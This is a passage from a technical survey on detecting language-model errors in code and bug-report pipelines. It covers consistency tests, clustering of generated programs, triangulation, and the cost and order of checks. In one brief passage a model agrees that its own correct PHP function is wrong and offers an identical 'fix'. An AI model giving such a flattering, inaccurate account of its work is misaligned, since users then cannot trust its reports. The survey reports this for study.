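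The absence of a conflict is only weak evidence that the answers are correct. In about 27% of the tests by Cho and colleagues, the model's first answer was wrong but the relation still held. Another 10% had a wrong first answer and a conflict, so the tests exposed only about a quarter of the wrong first answers. The share for code may differ, because these were language tasks and some allowed several correct answers where the answer key had only one.

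### When the relation is wrong

Consider two claims about the example program:

- `n` is at most 64 at line 4.
- Line 4 can write past `buf`.

Both claims are true when `n` is −1, although they look contradictory because `buf` holds 64 bytes. A developer misled by this might write a rule that rejects the second claim whenever the first is true, and that rule would reject answer D, the real bug.

None of the three responses to a conflict helps here. If the pipeline drops both answers, it loses the bug report. If it asks again and mentions the supposed contradiction, the model may withdraw a correct answer. Program analysis makes matters worse, because it correctly confirms that `n` is at most 64 and, under the rule, that counts as proof that the bug report is false.

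The mistake is in the rule, which assumes that

n ≤ 64 ⇒ size(n) ≤ 64

where size(n) is again the value after conversion to an unsigned type. The solver's result for the `copy_body` harness, n = −1, disproves this, and a developer can have a solver test other rules in the same way before the pipeline uses them. The correct rule needs the stronger condition 0 ≤ n ≤ 64, so the first question should be whether `n` is always between 0 and 64 at line 4. A model that answers "yes" to this and also reports an overflow of `buf` at line 4 really has contradicted itself.

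Published tests contain similar mistakes. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model proposed that adding spaces at the end of a YAML file (a text format for settings) should not change its content. This is usually true, but some blocks of text keep those spaces, so the test reported bugs that didn't exist. After the model revised the test program, three more hours of testing still produced 162 crashes, all from a single check in that program. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found that many publicly shared "behaviour-preserving" code changes do alter behaviour.

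With an exact relation such as x² = (−x)², every false alarm means somebody has specified the relation wrongly. Relations between ordinary sentences are looser. Cho and colleagues examined 967 conflicts by hand and judged only 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a rewrite that changed the question too much or too little. Repeating a failed test didn't reliably separate real faults from false alarms, since 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed in all ten runs.

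Questions about code can come closer to the case where the answers must agree exactly, because software can check many of the rewrites. But in Python, swapping the two sides of a `+` is harmless for whole numbers and can change the result for text. Running the code's tests before and after a rewrite catches many such errors, though only for inputs the tests cover.

### Early results on text and library advice

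The first large measurements are from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023), Mündler, He and colleagues had four models write 360 short encyclopedia entries about 30 subjects. For each sentence, they gave the model the preceding text and part of a fact, such as "He was born", and had it write the sentence again. They then asked a model whether the two versions contradicted each other.

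Human judges found that 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences had a contradictory counterpart. The rate was 15.7% for GPT-4 and 22.9% for Vicuna-13B, the weakest of the four models. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both sentences were false. In one of these, ChatGPT gave a researcher's birth year as 1955 and then as 1960, but the correct year was 1957, so a vote between the two answers could not have produced the right one.

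ChatGPT detected its own contradictions with 84.2% precision and 83.2% recall. To correct a text, it removed only the conflicting detail, so "born in 1955 in the United States" became "born in the United States". This eliminated 89.5% of the contradictions with little loss of other information, but detection alone used 79 times as many tokens as writing the text. Mündler and colleagues also note that their method can't detect a false statement that a model repeats consistently.

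*ChatGPT Incorrectness Detection in Software Reviews* (Tanzil, Khan and Uddin, 2024) describes CID, a tool that checks GPT-3.5's advice about software libraries. CID has the model answer a question about a library, such as how easy it is to use, from a discussion on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. The model then splits its answer into separate explanations. In another session, the model writes three challenges to each explanation, beginning with "Why", "How" and "Really". CID poses each challenge twice, once with an irrelevant clause added to make it harder. A trained classifier then uses 24 similarity scores between the questions and answers to predict whether the explanation is wrong.

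On 341 explanations from 100 discussions, CID reached an F1 score of 0.74, or 0.75 without the "How" questions. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.) Because 276 of the explanations were correct, a program that accepted all 341 would have been right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for CID. For all three classifiers the researchers tried, recall equals accuracy, which suggests the scores are weighted averages over correct and incorrect explanations. If so, accepting every explanation would have given an F1 score of 0.72.

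Tanzil and colleagues traced 9% of CID's errors to cases where ChatGPT made the same wrong inference in every answer. In another 24%, text similarity was a poor indicator of correctness. For example, if ChatGPT admitted the mistake in all its follow-up answers, those answers resembled each other, and the classifier treated the resemblance as a sign of correctness. Comparing fixed claims would have shown that the follow-up answers all contradicted the original explanation.

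### Models judging their own code

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, had GPT-3.5 complete small programs without introducing security flaws and then assess the results. Of 48 usable programs, 13 were vulnerable, according to CodeQL and three experienced developers. The verdict depended heavily on the wording of the question:

| Question | Programs called vulnerable | Real flaws found (of 13) | Sound programs flagged (of 35) |
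|---|---|---|---|
| Is the code vulnerable or non-vulnerable? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is it true that the code has vulnerabilities? | 41 | 10 | 31 |
| Is it true that the code has no vulnerabilities? | 18 | 7 | 11 |

The last two questions are exact opposites. The model classified 41 of the 48 programs as having vulnerabilities and 30 as having none, so it must have given contradictory answers for at least 23. A negation test would have caught these cases, but dropping the contradictory answers would have left at most 25 programs with a verdict.

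GPT-4 had the same weakness. It called 40 of its 49 programs non-vulnerable when asked directly, yet agreed that 35 of the 49 had vulnerabilities. It therefore contradicted itself on at least 26 programs.

Yu and colleagues also count it as a contradiction when ChatGPT is told to write a correct program and later calls that program incorrect. This is weaker evidence, because writing a program in response to that instruction isn't the same as claiming it is correct. The opposite error, accepting a faulty program as correct, was much more common. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 recognised at most 17% of its faulty programs in any of the code-generation test sets.

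In one case, the model wrote a correct PHP function. When a prompt claimed the function was wrong, the model agreed and supplied a "correction" identical to the original. A pipeline can catch this kind of self-contradiction by comparing the two versions, without asking a second question.

### "Which are correct?" and "Which are incorrect?"

*Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (Ahn and Yin, 2025) includes a multiple-choice question about the largest whole number n for which 101 × n² is at most 10,000, with the options 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. GPT-4 chose 9, which is right, when asked for the correct options, but it listed 9, 10 and 11 when asked for the incorrect ones.

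Ahn and Yin score such conflicts by comparing two sets. D contains the options the model calls correct, and K contains those left after removing the ones it calls incorrect:

inconsistency = 1 − 2 |D ∩ K| / (|D| + |K|)

In the example, D is {9} and K is {7, 8}. The two sets share no elements, so the score is 1, or 100%. GPT-4 averaged about 40% across three sets of mostly mathematical questions, and the small Llama 3 model averaged about 80%. The scores barely changed when the researchers repeated or reworded the prompts.

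An incomplete list of incorrect options also lowers the score, so these figures don't mean that GPT-4 contradicted itself on 40% of the questions. If it had named 9 as correct and listed only 7 and 8 as incorrect, K would be {9, 10, 11} and the score 50%, although no option appears in both answers. Asking about each option separately, and allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer, avoids this ambiguity.

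Some of the conflicts seem to come from the negative wording. Across six models, the scores correlated (0.67) with error rates on a separate negation test. Reminding GPT-4 that incorrect options are those that aren't correct lowered its score. For code, it is therefore better to ask whether a result is "zero or more" than whether it is "not negative".

Ahn and Yin also tried keeping only the answers that both prompts supported. Compared with a majority vote over repeated answers, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4 and GPT-4o by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points, but slightly lowered the small Llama 3 model's accuracy on two of the three sets.

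### Newer models and rewritten code

Contradictions of this kind have become much rarer in at least one newer model. *MuCoCo* (Chua, Lwin and Soremekun, 2026) tested seven models on programming tasks from four benchmarks. Its tool makes eleven kinds of change that should preserve a program's behaviour, such as renaming variables, turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, or replacing 5 with 4 + 1. The tool runs the benchmark's tests on each rewritten program to confirm it still works, then gives the model both versions of the task.

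A pair counted as inconsistent if only one answer was correct, if only one was usable, or if both were wrong in different ways. Generated programs were compared by which tests they passed. Of 147,935 pairs, 14.8% were inconsistent.

| Model | All changes | Renaming and similar changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.9% | 3.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 18.2% | 17.4% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.5% | 16.5% | 66.8% |
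| Llama 3.1 | 21.2% | 24.7% | 50.0% |

Chua and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rate to its ability to reason before answering. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current models may do better. However, the tasks were mostly short, self-contained programs, and a model may be less consistent about a driver with thousands of lines. Some of the differences may also be ordinary variation between runs, which a pipeline can estimate by sending some of the original questions twice.

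Many wrong answers produced no conflict. Across the seven models, about 31% of the answers were wrong, but only 14.8% of the pairs were inconsistent. Even if every inconsistent pair exposed one wrong answer, more than half of the wrong answers would have gone unnoticed. For GPT-5, with 4.2% wrong answers and 2.9% inconsistent pairs, the same calculation gives at least 30% unnoticed.

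## Comparing several generated programs by running them

When a pipeline needs a program from a model, it can sample several versions and compare them, much as it compares repeated verdicts. Comparing their text doesn't work well. These two C functions both check whether a length fits into a 64-byte buffer:

```c
int fits_a(int n) { return n <= 64; }
int fits_b(int n) { return !(n > 64); }
```

A vote on text counts the two functions as different answers, although they return the same result for every `n`. Adding `n >= 0 &&` to the first one changes only a few characters, but it changes the result for more than two billion negative numbers. The pipeline therefore has to compare what the programs do.

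### Grouping programs by their outputs

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Sample several programs for the same request, each in a new session.
2. Collect a shared set of test inputs, which a model can also write.
3. Run every program on every input, isolated and with a time limit, and record the outputs.
4. Put programs into the same group if their outputs match on every input.
5. Return a program from the largest group, or decline to answer if that group is too small.

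Nobody has to know the right outputs, so the method works for tasks that have no tests.

In N-version programming, which predates language models, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the versions vote on each result. This helps only if the versions fail on different inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions often failed on the same inputs, partly because the programmers had interpreted an ambiguous specification in the same way. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) examines the same question with programs from 23 models. Groups of three programs with a majority vote were more reliable on average than single programs.

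### The chance that two programs disagree

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn disagreement between programs into a number. Let f and g be two programs that a model writes independently for the same task, X a random input, and f* a correct program. The study defines

error: E = P(f(X) ≠ f*(X))

incoherence: I = P(f(X) ≠ g(X))

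A pipeline can estimate I without having f*. If f and g give different outputs for an input, at least one of them is wrong. The probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so

I ≤ P(f is wrong) + P(g is wrong) = 2E

The two probabilities are equal because f and g come from the same model and the same request. The average error, E, is therefore at least half the incoherence, as the paper's theorem states. The proof assumes that every input has exactly one right output. Because E is averaged over programs and inputs, it can be small even if every program has a rare bug.

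Suppose that a model writes six versions of the length check. Four test only `n <= 64`, and two also test `n >= 0`. The test inputs are the 201 whole numbers from −100 to 100. All six versions are right on the 101 numbers that aren't negative. On the 100 negative numbers, four versions wrongly accept the length and two reject it. Two versions drawn at random (possibly the same one twice, as in the study's own estimates) disagree there with probability 2 × 4/6 × 2/6 = 4/9. This gives

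I = 100/201 × 4/9 ≈ 0.22

E = 100/201 × 4/6 ≈ 0.33

The bound guarantees an error of at least 0.11, which is true but only a third of the real value. Changing the number of faulty versions shows why incoherence is hard to interpret:

| Faulty versions (of 6) | Incoherence | Guaranteed error | Actual error | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | right |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.17 | right |
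| 4 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.33 | wrong |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | wrong |

Incoherence doesn't distinguish two faulty versions from four, or none from six. With four faulty versions, the pipeline returns a check that lets −1 through, which is the bug in answer D. If no test input is negative, all six versions produce the same results, and the pipeline accepts one of them with full confidence. This could easily happen, because a model that fails to handle negative lengths in the program may also leave them out of the test inputs.

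### How often disagreement exposes an error

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two sets of short Python exercises, 426 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and a fuzzer (a tool that randomly alters existing inputs) produced 1,000 test inputs. Among the tasks where the programs made at least one error, 69% on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval also had programs whose outputs differed. The paper describes this as finding about two-thirds of incorrect programs, but the percentages are shares of tasks.

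The study reports no false positives. This follows from the theorem, so it holds only where the task has a single right output. The fuzzer preserves an input's type but may ignore the task's unstated limits, for example by passing a negative number to a function that expects a count. Two programs that are correct for every sensible input may then disagree. The study counts this as an error because it treats the benchmark's own solution as right on every input. That may partly explain why even Claude 4 Opus had an average error of 27% on MBPP, which is high for simple exercises.

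With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task exposed 40% of the faulty tasks, ten exposed 72%, and 50 exposed 81%. Valentin and colleagues report a gain of eight points from using 50 programs instead of ten. On HumanEval the gain was 11 points. Model fees for MBPP rose from $9 to $44. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 with ten programs did almost as much for a few extra cents, increasing the rate on MBPP from 71% to 81%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since a higher temperature may also cause more one-off mistakes, which are the easiest to detect.

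When all ten programs agreed, the average error was still 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% for all tasks. The extended version of the paper, *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025), gives the detection rate for each model. The rate was over 90% on both benchmarks for a small Llama 3 model, but only 30% on HumanEval for Claude 4 Opus and 28% for Claude 4 Sonnet. These two made the fewest errors on HumanEval but tended to repeat them. Some other capable models of that time, such as DeepSeek R1, had rates of around 75%, so disagreement doesn't necessarily become less useful as models improve.

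### Returning a program only if enough others agree

*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) uses the size of the largest group to decide whether to answer. For each task in LiveCodeBench, a set of harder programming problems, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku wrote 50 programs each, and GPT-4o wrote the test inputs. The system returned a program only if the largest group's share of the 100 programs reached a threshold.

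| Rule | Tasks answered | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Return a random program | 100% | about 65% |
| Always use the largest group | 100% | 49% |
| Threshold for 2% error | 36.8% | 2% |
| Strict threshold | 15.6% | 0% |

Most of the improvement comes from declining to answer some tasks. Voting alone lowered the error from 65% to 49%, and the tasks the system answered were probably easier than average. Testing single programs on those same tasks would have shown how much voting helped there.

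The researchers chose the thresholds on the same tasks they used to measure the error, so results on new tasks would probably be worse. They also left out seven of the 219 tasks because these had several right outputs. With those included, the system could answer only 31% of tasks at the 2% level. With the strict threshold, the system gave 33 answers, all correct, but by the calculation used earlier for false alarms, the true error rate could still be nearly 9%.

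Ravuri and Amarasinghe argue that programs with random mistakes fall into many small groups, while programs that share a misreading of the task form a large one. On HumanEval, four wrong programs passed the threshold for 2% error, and in each case the model had misunderstood the prompt. The model solved all four tasks after the researchers added a clarifying sentence to each.

Drawing more samples doesn't help when the model misreads the task. The paper proves that the chance of accepting a group whose true share is below the threshold shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows, but a group can make up a large share of the model's output and still be wrong.

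Using several models can break up such a group. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) samples from several models, assuming the models reproduce the correct behaviour more consistently than any wrong one. Another refinement measures how far the outputs differ. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares two tasks on which ten programs split into groups of eight and two. The programs' correctness differed between the tasks, which the paper attributes to the distance between the groups' outputs.

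The threshold should come from separate tasks with known tests. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) choose it this way in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* and obtain a statistical guarantee. In their main setting, they can be 90% confident that the average risk is at most 20%, where a task's risk is the chance that three sampled programs are all wrong.

This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because a declined task counts as zero risk. If the system declines half of all tasks, the risk on the other half can be as high as 40%. New tasks must also resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Zhou and colleagues report no significant drop when they set the threshold on MBPP and applied it to HumanEval, but their results for one of the four models, Qwen2.5-Coder, suggest otherwise. With the threshold set on HumanEval, 73% of the tasks the system declined were ones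 the model was likely to fail, compared with 41% when the threshold came from MBPP.

### Which inputs to use

If two programs differ on a share δ of all inputs, the chance that m random inputs all miss the difference is

(1 − δ)^m

Omitting the check `n >= 0` changes the output for about half the integers from −100 to 100 (δ ≈ 0.5), so ten random inputs will almost certainly expose the error. Writing `n < 64` instead of `n <= 64` changes the output only at 64 (δ = 1/201), so 100 random inputs will miss the error 61% of the time. Deliberately testing 63, 64 and 65 will expose it.

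*Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) compared several sources of test inputs using Gemini models. In the best method, a model lists kinds of input, such as "an empty list" or "a sorted list with duplicates", and then writes concrete examples of each. With Gemini 3 Flash on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, this method selected a correct program for 97–98% of tasks. Random inputs gave 89%, and the few examples in the task description gave 86–87%. Three ways of using the outputs to choose a program gave results within 1.4 points of each other. The number of inputs also mattered less than their quality. In a separate run, five inputs gave 95% and thirty gave 97%.

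Some generated inputs will be invalid. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a function for the Fibonacci sequence that receives a negative number. One program stops with an error, another returns 0, and a third calls itself until it crashes, although all three are right for every valid input. Pipelines handle this in different ways:

- **Count the error as an output:** Jiang and colleagues record the type of error and compare it like any other result.
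- **Ignore the failed run:** *CoSPlay* (2026) treats it as missing evidence, so two programs can still match on their other inputs.
- **Drop the input:** Zhou and colleagues remove inputs on which too many programs fail or the outputs vary too much.

Dropping inputs improved Zhou and colleagues' results in most tests, but it can remove the evidence of a bug. For example, given an input of −1, four of the six length checks return one result and two return the other. A filter that treats disagreement as a sign of an invalid input may discard −1, which would make all six versions look identical.

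Discarding a program because it fails on even one generated input is worse than keeping it. Jiang and colleagues tested this common rule, which gave a correct program for only 44–77% of HumanEval+ tasks, while the methods that kept such programs reached 92–99%.

### Checking a solution against the inverse problem

Programs generated for the same request tend to contain the same mistakes. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, therefore have the model also solve a related problem that probably needs a different algorithm. One choice is the inverse problem, which is to find the inputs that produce a given output.

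The inverse of the length check takes "accept" or "reject" and lists every number from −100 to 100 that gives that result. A correct inverse lists 0 to 64 for "accept". The faulty check accepts −1, so it doesn't match this inverse. The check that also tests `n >= 0` does match, and the pipeline returns it even if most of the sampled versions are faulty.

The two problems must be linked so that each possible behaviour of a program for the first corresponds to exactly one behaviour for the second, and correct solutions correspond to correct solutions. A wrong program can then match only an inverse with the corresponding mistake. A looser test, such as "the function never accepts a number above 64", would accept both the faulty and the correct length check. When GPT-4o wrote tests of this looser kind for LiveCodeBench, 15% of those that matched at least one program did not distinguish a correct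 program from an incorrect one.

Dai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a match of this kind is better evidence than agreement between two ordinary samples, which is the basis of plurality voting (choosing the most common behaviour). Let π_i be the probability that the model writes a program with behaviour i, and let c be the correct behaviour. If two programs for the same problem agree, the probability that they are correct is

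π_c² / Σ π_i²

With triangulation, a program with behaviour i has to match its counterpart σ(i) in the second problem, so the probability is

π_c π_σ(c) / Σ π_i π_σ(i)

Suppose a generated program has the correct behaviour with probability 0.3, and two wrong behaviours have probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. Two programs that agree are then correct with probability 0.09 / 0.38, or 24%. Triangulation instead compares a program for the original problem with one for a second problem. If the second program is also correct with probability 0.3, but the counterparts of the two mistakes have probabilities 0.2 and 0.5 respectively, a matching pair is correct with probability 0.09 / 0.29, or 31%. Triangulation gains nothing if the common mistake stays common in the second problem.

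The proof mainly assumes that the model can't tell apart certain problems that have different solutions, so it writes the same mix of programs for them. A mistake that is common for one problem then may not correspond to a common mistake for the other. The proof also assumes that each problem has one correct solution, that different mistakes have different probabilities, and that the second problem is as easy to solve as the first. A more general version requires only that the transformation changes the probabilities of correct solutions less than those of mistakes.

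These assumptions imply that a suitable transformation exists, but not that inversion is suitable. Dai and colleagues therefore tested the last condition on three models and three transformations. It held in eight of the nine combinations, and the ninth had too little data to show a difference.

The main experiment used 175 LiveCodeBench problems and 30 samples per problem from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Programs that matched their counterparts were correct more often than programs that passed the best alternative check, by an average of 16 percentage points. Triangulation was also a more reliable way to choose programs than accepting any group with at least half the samples. The share of returned programs that were correct was about 7 points higher, and the F1 score for declining the right tasks was 7 or 8 points higher (the paper gives both figures). On one problem from another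 benchmark, triangulation found the correct solution even though only 7% of GPT-4o's samples were correct and 23% shared the same mistake.

In about two-thirds of its failures, the method declined to return a program although a correct one was available, usually because the model couldn't solve the transformed problem. In the other third, it returned a wrong program. Half of these errors occurred because both solutions contained the same mistake, often because the model had built the inverse around its own solution to the original problem. For the length check, such an inverse would test every number from −100 to 100 with `n <= 64` and list those that pass, including −1, so it would agree with the faulty check. Weak test inputs caused most of the remaining errors.

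### Several right outputs, side effects and cost

Some tasks have more than one correct output. If the request is to return any positive number from a list, one program may return the first and another the largest. Both are correct but their outputs differ, so the bound on error no longer holds. The correct programs may also split into several small groups, leaving a wrong group as the largest. Dai and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of programming-contest problems have several correct outputs, and ordinary requests are usually less precise.

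Their solution is a third program that lists every valid output for an input. The pipeline checks this list against the inverse problem and then tests whether the candidate program's output is on it. On 31 such problems, this was 10 points more reliable than requiring half the samples to agree, but there were too few problems to rule out chance. In simple cases, such as when order doesn't matter, the pipeline can just sort the outputs before comparing them. For decimal numbers, Jiang and colleagues round to six places.

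Comparing return values also misses side effects, such as changes to files, messages to other machines, and damage to memory. The pipeline has to record these separately and give each program a fresh copy of the files and data it starts from. Programs that use random numbers or the current time can return different values when run again on the same input. Comparing return values also doesn't show whether a program is fast enough. In about half of the LiveCodeBench tasks where Ravuri and Amarasinghe's largest group failed, its program used a valid method but was too slow for the official tests.

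Running the programs takes much less time than generating them. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the 2,500 runs per task (50 programs on 50 inputs) took 10 to 30 seconds, while the model calls took 90 to 700 seconds. Triangulation used 4.9 times as many tokens as plurality voting and took 2.5 times as long.

Generating and comparing many programs may bring no benefit when the model is strong and the tasks are easy. On MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, a single program from Gemini 3 Flash at temperature 0 was correct for 95.2% of tasks. Choosing from 50 programs at temperature 0.8 gave between 91.0% and 95.2%, depending on how long the model reasoned. Across all the models and both benchmarks, grouping selected a wrong program in 119 cases where the samples included a correct one. The single program at temperature 0 was correct in 88 of those cases.

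## Combining the checks: order, cost and what still gets through

A developer who combines several checks must choose their order and decide what happens to an answer that fails a check, passes it or gets no clear result.

### Cheap and certain checks first

The checks vary widely in how much time and money they take. Looking up the names in a short snippet takes about a millisecond. In the Tencent study by Du and colleagues, checking one alarm with a model cost between $0.0011 and $0.12. A harness in Evident costs about $0.50 and takes several minutes of computing. Human review is the most expensive check.

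Suppose check A costs c_A per report and rejects a share r_A of the reports, and check B costs c_B and rejects a share r_B, whichever runs first. The average cost per report is

A first: c_A + (1 − r_A) c_B

B first: c_B + (1 − r_B) c_A

Running check A before check B is cheaper if A costs less per rejection (c_A / r_A < c_B / r_B), so the pipeline should start with the check that has the lowest cost per rejection. A lookup that costs almost nothing should run first even if it rejects few reports.

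If every check judges each report separately and can only reject it, the order affects how much work the checks take but not which reports survive, because a report has to pass them all. The order can affect the result when a check can accept or alter a report. For example, a report accepted by an earlier majority vote never reaches the prover. If the model rewrites an answer after a failed check, the new answer has to go through the earlier checks again, since it may contain a new invented name.

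The formula also doesn't account for wrong rejections. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a pipeline that lists possible bugs, has a model drop those it considers unexploitable, works out the conditions for an attack on the rest, and then writes and runs exploits. Dropping candidates early saves expensive runs, but if the model drops a real bug, the pipeline never runs the exploit that could have confirmed it. It is safer to use such an uncertain check to decide which candidates to test first.

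### What each check may decide

Li and colleagues point out that confirming a bug takes only one execution that triggers it, while dismissing a warning means ruling out all such executions. A check can therefore be good enough for one of these decisions but not the other.

| Result | What the pipeline can do |
|---|---|
| Name or line not found | Reject the answer, keep the alert, and ask again with the real source |
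| Impossible order | Reject the path, provided the control-flow graph is complete |
| Names, lines and order are all possible | Go on to the next check |
| Repeated answers differ, or linked answers conflict | Test further or pass to a person |
| Repeated answers agree | Go on to the next check |
| Valid crash | Accept the bug |
| Proof with a checked harness | Dismiss the warning |
| No crash, failed build or timeout | Pass to a person |

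*SBVUL* (2026), a system that looks for vulnerable statements, has an agent classify each candidate as confirmed, ruled out or uncertain. An empty result from a tool doesn't count as evidence either way. An optional last step labels a function vulnerable if at least one candidate is confirmed and benign otherwise, so it treats "uncertain" the same as "ruled out". A third verdict is therefore useful only if the next program in the pipeline can treat it differently from "ruled out".

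A model shouldn't be able to overrule a proof. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the final decision, it lost four real bugs and dismissed only 98 false alarms, while the analyser alone dismissed 102.

### An illustrative example with 1,000 reports

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model reports 1,000 bugs, 200 of which are real, and three checks remove reports in turn:

| Check | False reports removed | True reports removed | True left | False left | Precision |
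|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | – | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Existence | 145 | 4 | 196 | 655 | 23% |
| Order | 230 | 0 | 196 | 425 | 32% |
| Agreement | 170 | 20 | 176 | 255 | 41% |

The four true reports that fail the existence check might name functions that a macro creates. The 431 remaining reports go to a prover or a test run:

| Result | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 120 | 2 | 122 |
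| Refuted | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Left for a person | 56 | 103 | 159 |

Of the 159 reports left for a person, 103 (65%) are false. All 103 passed the lookup, so the names and lines they mention exist and the order they describe is possible. Like answer C, they make false claims about real names. Most also passed the agreement test, so the model made those claims consistently. The reviewer gets fewer reports than before, but they are harder to judge.

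The two false reports that pass the last check could come from an unrealistic test set-up. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes agents that reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications and tested each one by attacking a local copy of the site. Human reviewers then found that many of the reports were false. Some of the attacks worked only in the test environment, for example because the agents had missed a setting that differs on the live site.

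At ten minutes per report, a reviewer needs 26.5 hours for the 159 reports, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the pipeline finds 176 of the 200 real bugs. The agreement test causes 20 of the 24 misses.

### When a lost bug costs more than a false alarm

Let r be the cost of reviewing a report, L the cost of losing a real bug, and p the share of real bugs among the reports that a check rejects. Discarding a rejected report saves r and costs p × L on average, so it is worthwhile only if

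L < r / p

In the example, 20 of the 190 reports rejected by the agreement test are real. With r at ten minutes, discarding them makes sense only if missing a real bug is less harmful than using 95 minutes of a reviewer's time. For the existence check, the limit is about six hours. A security hole in a released product is almost always worse than 95 minutes of lost reviewer time, so a security pipeline should send the 190 reports to the prover instead, which would cost $95 at $0.50 each.

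The results on Android driver warnings can be read the same way. Evident kept 14 real bugs and 25 extra false alarms that BugLens dismissed. Reviewing them would take 6.5 hours, or 28 minutes per real bug. BugLens still has the higher accuracy, because a lost bug and a retained false alarm lower accuracy equally.

False alarms do more harm when they take up other people's time, as they did at curl. Missing a real bug may also do less harm there, because the next scan may find it. *Code-Augur* (2026) is strict and reports a bug only if it can trigger the bug from a point where data enters the program, and only if an attacker with the assumed abilities could do the same. A pipeline that repairs code automatically also has reason to be strict, because a false alarm may lead it to change working code.

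The same rule would be dangerous for sorting alerts, where a dismissal is often final. In the example, it would discard the 56 real bugs that the prover and test runs couldn't confirm.

### Results at Tencent

Du and colleagues compared six methods on their 433 alarms, using GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Qwen-3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the range across the four models.

| Method | Recall | Specificity |
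|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.62–0.84 | 0.26–0.52 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.76–0.94 | 0.24–0.40 |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.59–0.83 | 0.43–0.72 |
| Description of the bug type | 0.54–0.87 | 0.52–0.65 |
| LLM4SA | 0.65–0.86 | 0.84–0.96 |
| LLM4PFA | 0.75–0.88 | 0.94–0.98 |

Step-by-step reasoning mostly made the models keep more alarms of both kinds. The large improvement came from LLM4SA, which supplies the functions that call the suspect code and those it calls, and from LLM4PFA, which supplies conditions that static analysis has extracted. For LLM4PFA, the published rates correspond to these approximate counts:

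| Model | False alarms dismissed (of 328) | Real bugs lost (of 105) | Cost per alarm | Time per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 321 | 26 | $0.020 | 12.6 s |
| Claude Opus 4 | 308 | 13 | $0.12 | 16.7 s |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 321 | 22 | $0.0056 | 16.1 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 312 | 15 | $0.0025 | 58.3 s |

The four accuracies are between 0.93 and 0.94, although GPT-4o lost twice as many bugs as Claude. Using Claude instead of GPT-4o for all 433 alarms costs about $43 more and leaves people about 26 more alarms to review, half of them real bugs. That is roughly $3 and 20 minutes for each bug saved. DeepSeek-R1 was slower, but it lost only slightly more bugs than Claude at about a fiftieth of the price.

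According to Du and colleagues, companies expect a recall of 90%, but no model reached it. They conclude that the method can replace one of Tencent's two rounds of review but not both. If it replaces the first round, a person still sees every alarm the model dismisses. The model's explanations cut review time from about ten minutes to three. But a convincing explanation of a wrong dismissal may lead the reviewer to make the same mistake.

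The precision would probably be lower in daily use. The researchers left out alarms with incomplete code. With those included, more than 90% of Tencent's alarms are false. If 90% are false and Claude's recall and specificity stay the same, its precision falls from 0.83 to about 0.62. The excluded alarms may also be harder to judge because part of the code is missing.

### ZeroFalse and the meaning of "precision"

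*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to sort alerts that the analyser CodeQL raised about Java programs. The prompt contains the reported data-flow path with a note on each step, a short set of rules for the reported type of weakness, and a checklist. The model must answer in a fixed JSON format.

They count a correctly dismissed false alarm as a success, which reverses the usual meaning of the ratios. Their "recall" is the share of false alarms that were dismissed, and their "precision" is the share of dismissed alerts that were false. A recall of 0.91 therefore does not measure how many real bugs were kept. The next table shows their results as counts for OpenVuln, a set of 58 alerts from seven open-source projects.

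| Model | False alarms dismissed (of 35) | Real bugs dismissed (of 23) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32 | 0 | 0.955 |
| Grok 4 | 30 | 0 | 0.923 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33 | 5 | 0.904 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 17 | 0 | 0.654 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 0 | 0.372 |

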